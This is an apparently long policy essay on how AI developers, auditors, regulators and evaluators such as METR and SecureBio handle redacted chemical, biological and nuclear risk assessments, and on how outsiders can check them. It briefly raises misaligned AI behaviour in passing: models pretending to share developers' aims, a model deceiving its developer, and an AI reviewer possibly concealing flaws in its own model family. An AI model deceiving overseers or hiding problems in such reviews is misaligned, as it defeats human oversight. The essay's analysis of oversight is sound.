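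The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. It can redact the auditor's criticism of its redactions if it can justify this on the same statutory grounds. State officials also receive the redacted version, though the act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. Next year's auditor could object to an improper redaction in this year's report, but readers wouldn't learn of the objection until then.

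An auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. Penalties match New York's, and skipping the audit is a violation.

### Voluntary verification

California took up outside checking again in September 2026 but did not make it compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day that month. Under SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and it has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria.

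SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, although *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, presents the bill as California taking the lead on assessing these risks. The bill also does not entitle verifiers to see unredacted documents, so their access depends on what the developer agrees to. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and conflicts of interest, but they may redact those reports on almost the same grounds as developers.

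Developers still have a reason to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the court can consider the developer's audit if it met a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't decide the case. The incentive to have a CBRN threat model audited is probably strongest for companies that expect the audit to go well.

AB 1405, which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), covers auditors. CIO Dive describes it as creating a state registry with standards for independence and integrity. A pre-enactment version, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances and restricted audits of companies that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Rules like these make it easier for a developer to trust an auditor with a dangerous document, but they don't require the developer to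 share it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it. The accord isn't legally binding, so a company that showed its auditor only the redacted report would not break any law by departing from the accord. Nor does the accord override the state laws. A federal statute could, and SB 53 expressly yields to any federal law that pre-empts it.

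### The European report to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety and society. They can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

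METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has combined the chapter with the requirements of SB 53 in a template for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template marks which passages come from which source. METR says the template isn't its own recommendation, and some details are illustrative.

In the template, the developer prepares a comprehensive report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the European market. The report goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the public gets summaries of the framework and the model report. Under the Code, developers need to publish the summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

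Developers must always analyse four risks, including CBRN. According to METR, they must also reassess their most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. Outside evaluators receive the most capable versions of a model, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Access to versions with minimal safeguards would keep refusals from hiding what a model can do.

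The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

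If a developer's report summarised its biological threat model too briefly, the EU's AI Office could ask for the rest, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power under SB 53. The AI Office may still not receive everything, because American secrecy law would probably prevent a US company from sending it classified findings about nuclear weapons.

### Who can test a redaction

| Law | What outside readers learn about a missing passage | Who has a right to the full text | Maximum fine |
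|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | That it is missing, and usually why | Nobody named | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | Nobody named | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | An auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly nothing, since a summary need not mark its gaps | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

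Anthropic's list of ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model includes a redacted item. Under California's rules, a biosecurity researcher can see that the item exists and complain if the explanation is inadequate, but she can't find out whether the passage was dangerous. If the same item appeared in a full European report, officials could read it, ask whether any safeguard covers it and test the model. However, the researcher might not learn from the public summary that an item was missing, and officials who thought the secrecy excessive wouldn't necessarily tell her.

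Publishing with redactions is therefore better for showing outsiders where information has been withheld, while reporting to a regulator makes that information easier to check. Only the European system currently lets someone outside the company routinely check a CBRN redaction. Illinois will add a second way to do this in 2028. In California and New York, checking a redaction depends on a lawsuit, a whistleblower or the developer's consent.

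Someone with the right to read a passage may still judge it badly, as the US biosecurity board's split over bird flu suggests. A regulator or auditor without weapons expertise would have even more trouble, and might defer to the company that wrote it.

More readers also mean more chances of a leak. An office that held full threat models from every large developer would be an attractive target for a hostile state. Illinois's on-site review avoids this but is less convenient, and a regulator could use the same method for only the few passages that would help an attacker most.

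The two designs can also be combined. New York's original act would have required developers to publish a redacted protocol and show officials the full one. If it had also required officials to state publicly whether they found the redactions justified, readers would have learned where text had been removed and whether someone independent had accepted the removals.

### How disclosure duties can discourage testing

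METR has argued that badly designed duties may discourage developers from looking for problems. The state laws create some of the conditions for this. California requires a developer to summarise the risk assessments it carries out under its own framework, but the developer decides which assessments the framework includes. A company that runs a human trial and finds a large effect must summarise that result or risk a penalty for hiding it, and it can avoid both by not running the trial.

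The ban on misleading statements can have a similar effect. A company that hasn't studied a danger may be able to say in good faith that it knows of no serious risk. After a worrying test, it can no longer say so. The law also requires statements to be reasonable, and a court might find it unreasonable for a company to make confident claims about a danger it had avoided studying. That limits the advantage of not knowing, but the advantage is still larger than it should be.

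All three states define a reportable incident so narrowly that a classifier gap with no known harm would not normally count. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer. Anthropic therefore went beyond what the incident rules would have required when it published the results of its search for misuse during the classifier gap.

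If legislators made developers report such gaps too, and each report could bring a fine, a company that suspected a gap would have a reason not to search the old transcripts. A rule that punished companies for not looking and treated prompt reports leniently would reverse that incentive. It would also need to define a gap clearly, or regulators would receive so many trivial reports that they could miss a serious one.

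Requiring the tests themselves is a more direct answer. The European template has every large developer assess CBRN risk on a fixed schedule, so a company gains little by staying ignorant. California's rule is weaker. A developer must follow its own framework and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so it could still drop an awkward test if it explained why publicly.

It is too early to tell whether these laws have made developers test more or less. If developers do start to avoid tests that could produce awkward results, New York may be able to respond fastest, because its new office can consider extra reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation.

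## Independent reviewers who see the unredacted text

Developers sometimes give an external reviewer the full text of a risk assessment in confidence, even where no law requires it. The reviewer then publishes a judgement without repeating the dangerous parts.

Outsiders can also test the model or its safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), they can confirm a company's claims, use independent methods and supply extra expertise. The Forum recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company. A tester can measure how well a model answers questions about pathogens, but someone also has to read the threat model to judge whether the company drew the right conclusion from the score.

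### Anthropic's review procedure

Anthropic sets out its procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports in section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4). It wants such review to become regular practice, but calls this an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

Anthropic picks the reviewer, but it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose the board. Reviewers need significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The listed requirements don't include biology or chemistry, but Anthropic can split a report between reviewers with different expertise, so a biosecurity organisation could review the chapters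 on weapons.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, its reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. That test is lenient, since an organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could pass it.

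The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do. Anthropic can withhold text only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and says it wouldn't withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Under these rules, a reviewer would normally see even the passages that Anthropic cut for public safety from its February chapter on known weapons.

Reviewers don't automatically get the documents behind the report. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions, but doesn't promise to provide test transcripts, grading rules or full internal threat models. It asks reviewers to judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risk, so a reviewer who received only a summary of a threat model could object in public. Anthropic also asks reviewers to judge the reasoning, explain any disagreement with key claims and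 recommend ways to reduce the risk.

Anthropic then asks four questions about the redactions, which the reviewer must answer without giving away what they hide.

| Question | What the reviewer judges | How it would apply to the February chapter on known weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The general nature and extent of the redactions | Ten passages, all about safeguards or ways around them |
| Justification | Whether the publicly stated reasons are right | Eight have a reason to assess, and two have none |
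| Balance | Whether Anthropic has weighed its legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency | Whether readers should have seen, for instance, more about how Anthropic vets exempt users |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction matters to the reviewer's disagreements with the report | Whether a reviewer who rejected the "very low" risk rating did so partly because of hidden text |

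The materiality question is too narrow. A reviewer might agree that the risk is low only because of a redacted passage. Readers would want to know that the conclusion depends on evidence they can't see, but the reviewer doesn't have to tell them. Anthropic could fix this by asking reviewers whether the redactions matter to any of their conclusions, including those that agree with the company.

A careless answer could also create an attention hazard. One of the February redactions hides a way an attacker might get lasting help from a model. If a reviewer wrote that this method worried her more than the published ones, she would be telling attackers it was worth looking for. A comment on the chapter as a whole would carry less risk.

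Anthropic asks for a public review within 30 days. Reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review, except for confidential information such as trade secrets, national security matters or a model's size. The company doesn't say who decides whether a sentence reveals confidential information. That could cause disputes in a review about weapons, because it is hard to criticise a threat model without mentioning the step it gets wrong.

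The review comes too late to affect most of the decisions in the report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report before the board and the Trust receive it. People are already using most of the models it covers. The August 2026 report described the situation as of 15 July and was published on 14 August. A reviewer who received it that day would have had until 13 September to review it, 60 days after the date it describes.

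Anthropic says it will try to finish reviews earlier, before the board and the Trust consider the report. Even then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally have the final say on whether the risk assessment was good enough, so a critical review can't stop a release, though it can embarrass Anthropic.

### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions leave readers of the public version unable to judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research.

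The second condition concerns automating AI research and is unrelated to weapons. If a new model crossed CB-2 but couldn't yet automate AI research, the policy wouldn't require a review, even if Anthropic redacted nearly the whole chapter on novel weapons. This is a realistic possibility. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might already give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new CB-2 definition, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

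It makes sense to require outside review once AI research is automated, because Anthropic expects that AI systems might by then do much of the work behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. This does not justify omitting outside review at CB-2, where outsiders can see less of the evidence. GovAI called the research threshold a very high bar and criticised the conditions for review as narrow.

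A report can also easily fail to meet the other condition, which covers only text that Anthropic has cut from the report. A brief summary with nothing marked as removed, like February's account of the threat model for known weapons, doesn't count. It helps that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets the definition.

The Trust can also ask for a review when neither condition applies. Anthropic gave it this power in version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, two months after the first Risk Report. The Trust can choose a private review, and then the public might learn nothing from it. It did not request a review of the August report, which was a strong candidate because it disclosed the classifier gap, and thezvi thinks it should at least request one next time.

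Anthropic could close most of the gap by requiring independent review of any weapons chapter that gives readers too little information to judge its conclusion, once a model has reached CB-1 or CB-2. This would mean only two to four reviews a year.

Anthropic also plans to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a required review took place but could not assess whether the conclusion about weapons was right, because the company limits the job to procedure.

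### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, though none of the reviews described here concerned weapons. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR and one of Anthropic's internal teams evidence that was not in a published report on the dangers of misaligned models. Both accepted the company's view of the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic says the exercise led it to revise its threat models substantially.

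In February 2026, METR received the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both the report's argument and its redactions, which sets a precedent for an outsider commenting publicly on redacted text. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

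METR was harsher about the February Risk Report's chapter on automated R&D, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic supplied non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

Part of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

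METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

The review therefore described the conclusion as probably right but poorly argued. Readers who see only a summary will struggle to make that distinction, and they cannot detect a miscounted answer. Such an error could matter more in a weapons assessment. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1, so one misreported opinion would have been a third of that evidence.

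METR's reason for accepting the conclusion wouldn't apply as well to weapons. A company that automated a field of research would probably want people to know, but someone building a weapon would hide it, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that a model hasn't helped anyone build one.

METR also handled revisions sensibly. Anthropic planned to change the chapter after receiving the criticism, so METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for the expected changes. It recommends that readers use the original review, and promised a further update if the final text changed its opinion. If METR had published only the later review, readers might not have learned how weak the first version was.

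A similar review of the weapons chapters might still have missed the classifier gap, which Anthropic itself hadn't noticed. To find a problem the company doesn't know about, reviewers need access to its systems and staff as well as its documents.

### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped create the virology test used on o3, has the subject knowledge to review weapons claims and has reported on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cite SecureBio's report in describing the minimum they would want for every major release, which is an assessor who sees all the non-public data behind the company's verdict, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic's policy guarantees less access than that.

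An assessor who only examines existing data can catch a bad inference or an unexplained threshold, but is less likely to discover an ability that the company's tests missed, because that usually takes new tests. A review of a Risk Report also can't cover a model that comes out afterwards. Anthropic let third parties test a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for some risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but did not disclose any independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The outside reviewers called this highly concerning.

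SecureBio has also tested models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its GPT-5.5 report separately from OpenAI's own account. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains the rules SecureBio follows, which build on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

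SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it had and says if its access was inadequate. A developer can still refuse a request, but it can't easily present a limited test as a thorough one.

SecureBio also withholds some of its questions from everyone outside the organisation. It checks for contamination by comparing the model's scores on these questions with its scores on the rest. SecureBio reports results only as overall statistics, so that a developer can't work out which questions to train on, and its terms forbid such training.

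Anthropic's rules for people who review a report cover many of the same problems as SecureBio's rules for testing a model.

| Issue | Anthropic's rules for reviewers | SecureBio's rules for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The full Risk Report and some follow-up answers | Its own tests of the model |
| Money | No financial interest in Anthropic, but no specific rule on fees | May take funding to cover costs, discloses it, and never lets it depend on results |
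| Developer's control over the text | Reviewer can't disclose confidential information | Developer sees a draft and can point out confidential business information, but can't hide bad results |
| Hazardous details | Reviewer can't reveal redacted content | SecureBio withholds them, using a list of topics called BioTIER or advice from outside experts |
| What readers learn about redactions | Whether they matter to the reviewer's disagreements | Whether they materially affect SecureBio's conclusions |

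SecureBio's rule in the last row is better because it also covers favourable conclusions.

These accounts of how SecureBio works are also self-reported. Readers can check some of them, such as whether a report discloses its funding, but not whether SecureBio ever softened a sentence after a developer saw the draft. An evaluator could reduce that doubt by keeping the first draft and showing it to another member of the AI Evaluator Forum on request.

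### Claude's check for excessive redaction

Anthropic tried using an AI reviewer, a copy of Claude Mythos 5, for its August Risk Report. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything Anthropic knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

Claude first disclosed a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the part it reviewed to be candid and largely faithful to the internal record, but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also fully redacted one incident rather than summarising it, although Claude considered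 it among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended.

Claude also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating for misalignment risk. Anthropic published these comments and called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it released the report without doing so.

An AI reviewer can search far more internal material than a visiting expert could read in a month, without exposing the hazardous passages to another person. Claude's comments were specific enough to embarrass the company, which is a good sign.

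But Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the result. Claude was also reviewing evidence about the safety of its own family of models. If a flaw in training made Claude models overlook a certain kind of problem, the reviewer would probably overlook it too. A model could also deliberately conceal problems, although nothing in the published account suggests that this happened.

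The criticised redaction concerned alignment rather than weapons, so it is little evidence of how well Claude would judge a redacted passage on biology. Anthropic trains its models to avoid giving dangerous biological details, which might make Claude too willing to approve such a redaction. The company could test this by adding harmless but embarrassing facts to a draft, redacting them on grounds of public safety, and counting how many of those redactions Claude objected to. The result would be more convincing if an outsider designed the test and received Claude's full answers.

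### The pledges to embed evaluators

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. As of early October, less than four weeks after the pledges, neither company appears to have published terms.

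Those terms will determine whether the pledges help with CBRN claims. An evaluator who sits in the office but sees only cyber incidents won't learn anything about a biological threat model. One who can read drafts as staff write them could find out why a threshold changed and whether anyone objected. She could also see material that was left out of the Risk Report and so never needed redacting.

An agreement that Anthropic signed with METR before the pledges gives some idea of what such access might look like. It covers cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It can also talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend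 it.

Such an investigation goes well beyond reading a finished report. For the classifier gap, outside investigators could have taken their own sample of the flagged red-teaming transcripts instead of relying on the few that Anthropic's staff read. But evaluators who spend months inside a company may grow sympathetic to the people they are checking. Rotating them regularly would help, though it might be hard to arrange because few people are qualified.

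### How independent the reviewers are

Payment is the most obvious threat to independence. A reviewer that depends on fees from developers has a reason to keep them happy, even if no single fee depends on the result. SecureBio turns down funding for some engagements and discloses what it accepts. Disclosure lets readers take the money into account but doesn't remove the incentive. Developers could instead pay into a common fund run by a third party, who would choose and pay the reviewer. A company that disliked a review would then have less influence over whether the reviewer was hired again.

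Reviewers' need for continued access can affect their independence as much as money can. METR needs Anthropic's consent to continue its investigation after eight weeks, and a reviewer under the Responsible Scaling Policy has no right to see the next report. Reviewers may fear that the company won't invite them back if they are critical. Anthropic agreed to the broader investigation after METR had criticised the February report, which is mildly reassuring. But one example doesn't show what the company would do if a reviewer rejected a conclusion that a profitable release depended on.

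A developer could give up some of this control by committing in advance to give reviewers access for several reports. It could also agree to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early. Neither step would require it to reveal anything about weapons.

So few people are qualified to review this work that conflicts of interest can arise which rules about money don't cover. According to *SecureBio*, a profile page about the organisation, SecureBio helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks. Deloitte, which had graded the plans in Anthropic's earlier human trial, worked on one set of these tests. If Anthropic asked SecureBio to review a verdict based on the tests it helped develop, SecureBio would partly be judging its own work.

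SecureBio could still review everything else, and the people who built a test often know its weaknesses best. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report, so Anthropic could ask another organisation to judge the tests while SecureBio judged the threat model and the safeguards. SecureBio's own rules require it to disclose relevant conflicts, including those that don't involve funding.

The pool of potential reviewers is growing. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the organisation's AI team tripled in size during 2025. But developers hire from the same small group of experts in both biology and AI. GovAI argues that Anthropic could encourage new review organisations by committing to work with them, since people are more likely to found one if they expect customers. Anthropic's decision to require review only in rare cases discourages people from founding them.

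Every additional reader also adds some risk of a leak. At least 200 employees already read Anthropic's unredacted reports, so five outside reviewers would increase the number of readers by at most 2.5%. The risk would probably rise by more than that, because reviewers may keep documents on computers that Anthropic doesn't control, and a small non-profit is unlikely to have a large AI company's defences against hackers.

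A voluntary review could reduce this risk by having reviewers read at least the most dangerous passages on site, as Illinois's audit law allows. Reviewers can report that a threshold is badly chosen without taking home a description of how to make a weapon.

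## Confidential sharing with governments and other developers

Anthropic could show an outside reviewer its whole biological threat model, because it wrote the threat model itself. It couldn't do the same for nuclear weapons, because a developer can't write the most important part of a nuclear threat model alone. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. Only officials with the right clearance can judge whether a chatbot's answer about weapon design is dangerous, and publicly confirming that an answer was correct would reveal a secret.

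### Building a nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after US nuclear weapons. That autumn, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), President Biden called on the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. NNSA staff tested Claude for a year in a secure environment by trying to get dangerous answers out of it.

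In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it, the NNSA and the department's laboratories had since built a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the main difficulty was that the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

The NNSA used its tests to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that someone may be asking about weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two organizations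 repeated the process.

| Information | Who held it | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons knowledge | NNSA | A list of indicators that Anthropic's staff could read |
| Examples of concerning and harmless prompts | NNSA | The examples |
| Artificial test prompts and the classifier's scores | Anthropic | The results, for checking |
| Real conversations with users | Anthropic | None for these tests |

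The same method could work for biology when a government agency knows something that a developer shouldn't. The agency could tell the developer how to recognise an indicator without explaining why it matters.

### What the nuclear test results show

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

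These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, roughly 220 would be concerning and only 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones. Even a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80.

A small error rate matters because most people who ask about nuclear technology have harmless reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and about 20,000 harmless ones.

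The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations, flagging some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is a fairer test than using prepared prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the testers' attempts the classifier caught or missed.

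The test also can't show whether the NNSA's list is complete. Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's indicators and based the test prompts on the agency's examples. A high score therefore means Anthropic successfully turned the list into a filter. If the NNSA left out a route to a weapon, the classifier and the test could both miss it. Checking for omissions would take cleared experts who hadn't written the list.

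Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has a more basic objection. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building*, she calls Anthropic's promise security theatre, because a model that was not trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them.

Her argument is strongest against the idea that Claude might recite a classified document. It is weaker if a model can infer something sensitive by combining public facts, or can help with engineering problems that aren't secret. A classifier may also be worth having if it detects someone trying to build a weapon, even when Claude's answers are useless to that person.

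The NNSA's year of testing probably gave it a good idea of how much Claude could contribute, but Anthropic's announcement includes no findings from those tests, so readers can't tell whether the classifier guards against a serious danger or a remote one. The NNSA might be able to publish a general judgement, such as whether Claude adds anything significant to public sources, without confirming that any particular answer is correct.

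### A 2024 plan for confidential reports

The nuclear work involved one developer and one agency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general system in which developers would report safety information in confidence to governments, each other and independent experts. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were based, so the plan partly reflects what a developer might accept.

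Its appendix on biosecurity shows who would receive what.

| Recipients | Examples of biological information |
|---|---|
| Governments only | Biology data used in training, methods for improving particular biological skills, intended users |
| Governments, participating developers and independent experts | How the developer tested for biological risk, the results, records of misuse, safeguards, plans for responding to an incident |

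This division protects trade secrets better than it protects dangerous information. Competitors could learn whether a developer's model can identify the most hazardous and accessible pathogens, but not how the developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum's later tiers are more restrictive about the weaknesses of specific models.

Kolt and colleagues recognise the danger of leaks and of misuse by the intended recipients. As one remedy, they suggest that a developer tell only some agencies about a dangerous ability, so that a biosecurity agency might receive details that a general AI office doesn't. This would suit CBRN threat models well, because a weapons specialist needs to know where novices fail, while an official writing rules for the whole industry may only need to know that the specialist found the developer's account convincing.

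Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting for free. But a developer that refuses to join may be the one that most needs a warning. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, an attacker can use the model whose developer hasn't been warned. Urgent warnings should probably go to every affected developer, and the rule should apply only to less urgent information.

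Other developers and experts could receive some reports without the company's name, which governments would still see, so that companies would be less afraid of embarrassment. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. If reporting became a legal duty, companies might test less thoroughly, so Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting them from some of the liability that their reports might create.

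They leave open whether a developer should report a fixed number of days before a release or when a model reaches a certain level of ability. For weapons risks, the second option seems better. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and officials who hear about a dangerous ability a week before the launch will have little time to check anything.

The plan assumed that voluntary reports could exist alongside government rules. In the United States, an order from President Biden already required developers of the largest models to give the government their adversarial test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so federal access to such results then depended mostly on agreements with companies.

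### What the US and UK institutes receive

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements of this kind in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which would test their models for national security risks before release. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both depend on developers' cooperation, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand documents.

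According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company told the two bodies how its safeguards worked so that they could concentrate their tests on likely weak points. It also gave them the classifiers' scores during testing. A score can show how close a classifier came to blocking a request, whereas an ordinary user sees only an answer or a refusal. The teams were in contact every day at critical stages.

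That is much more access than the public could safely have, because the scores would help an attacker as much as a tester. But it covers the safeguards and may not include the threat model behind them.

Recent model reports reveal less about the institutes' work in biology and chemistry than about their work on hacking. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section of less than two pages on the US centre's evaluation of the model's biological abilities, and the UK institute appears under cybersecurity. Anthropic concludes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The UK testing highlighted in that card took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

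The UK institute may well have privately tested these models for biological risks. If so, the tests may have influenced the developers' decisions, but readers can't tell from them whether anyone independent agreed with the verdict. A sentence confirming that the institute had tested the model, with or without its safeguards, would reveal nothing about weapons.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new chemistry test that the US centre developed with Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can have good or bad uses. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

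Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how serious the potential misuse was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

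Scale keeps the questions private and publishes the overall results. This is a good approach for a dangerous test, and it shows that government work on chemical risk can reach the public without the hazardous parts. However, the scores don't measure uplift, and measuring it would require a human trial.

### How well the US centre can do the job

Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient should be able to keep information secure, understand it, act on it and do so impartially. The US centre is currently poorly placed to do the last three.

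The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by La Nación. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

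The centre has also stopped publishing its AI safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company has an interest in a credible government tester, since a favourable result from a weak one won't convince many people.

Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, attributes this to two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others think the closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Kolt and colleagues named a White House office as a suitable recipient of developers' reports, so the connection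 isn't improper in itself, but it would be a problem if it kept the centre's scientists from reaching conclusions that the White House dislikes.

If the centre published its conclusions, outsiders could tell more easily. Developers could help by quoting those conclusions in their model reports, as McCaslin and colleagues already recommend for details that are too dangerous to publish. An institute could also require developers, as a condition of testing, to publish a short statement whatever the result.

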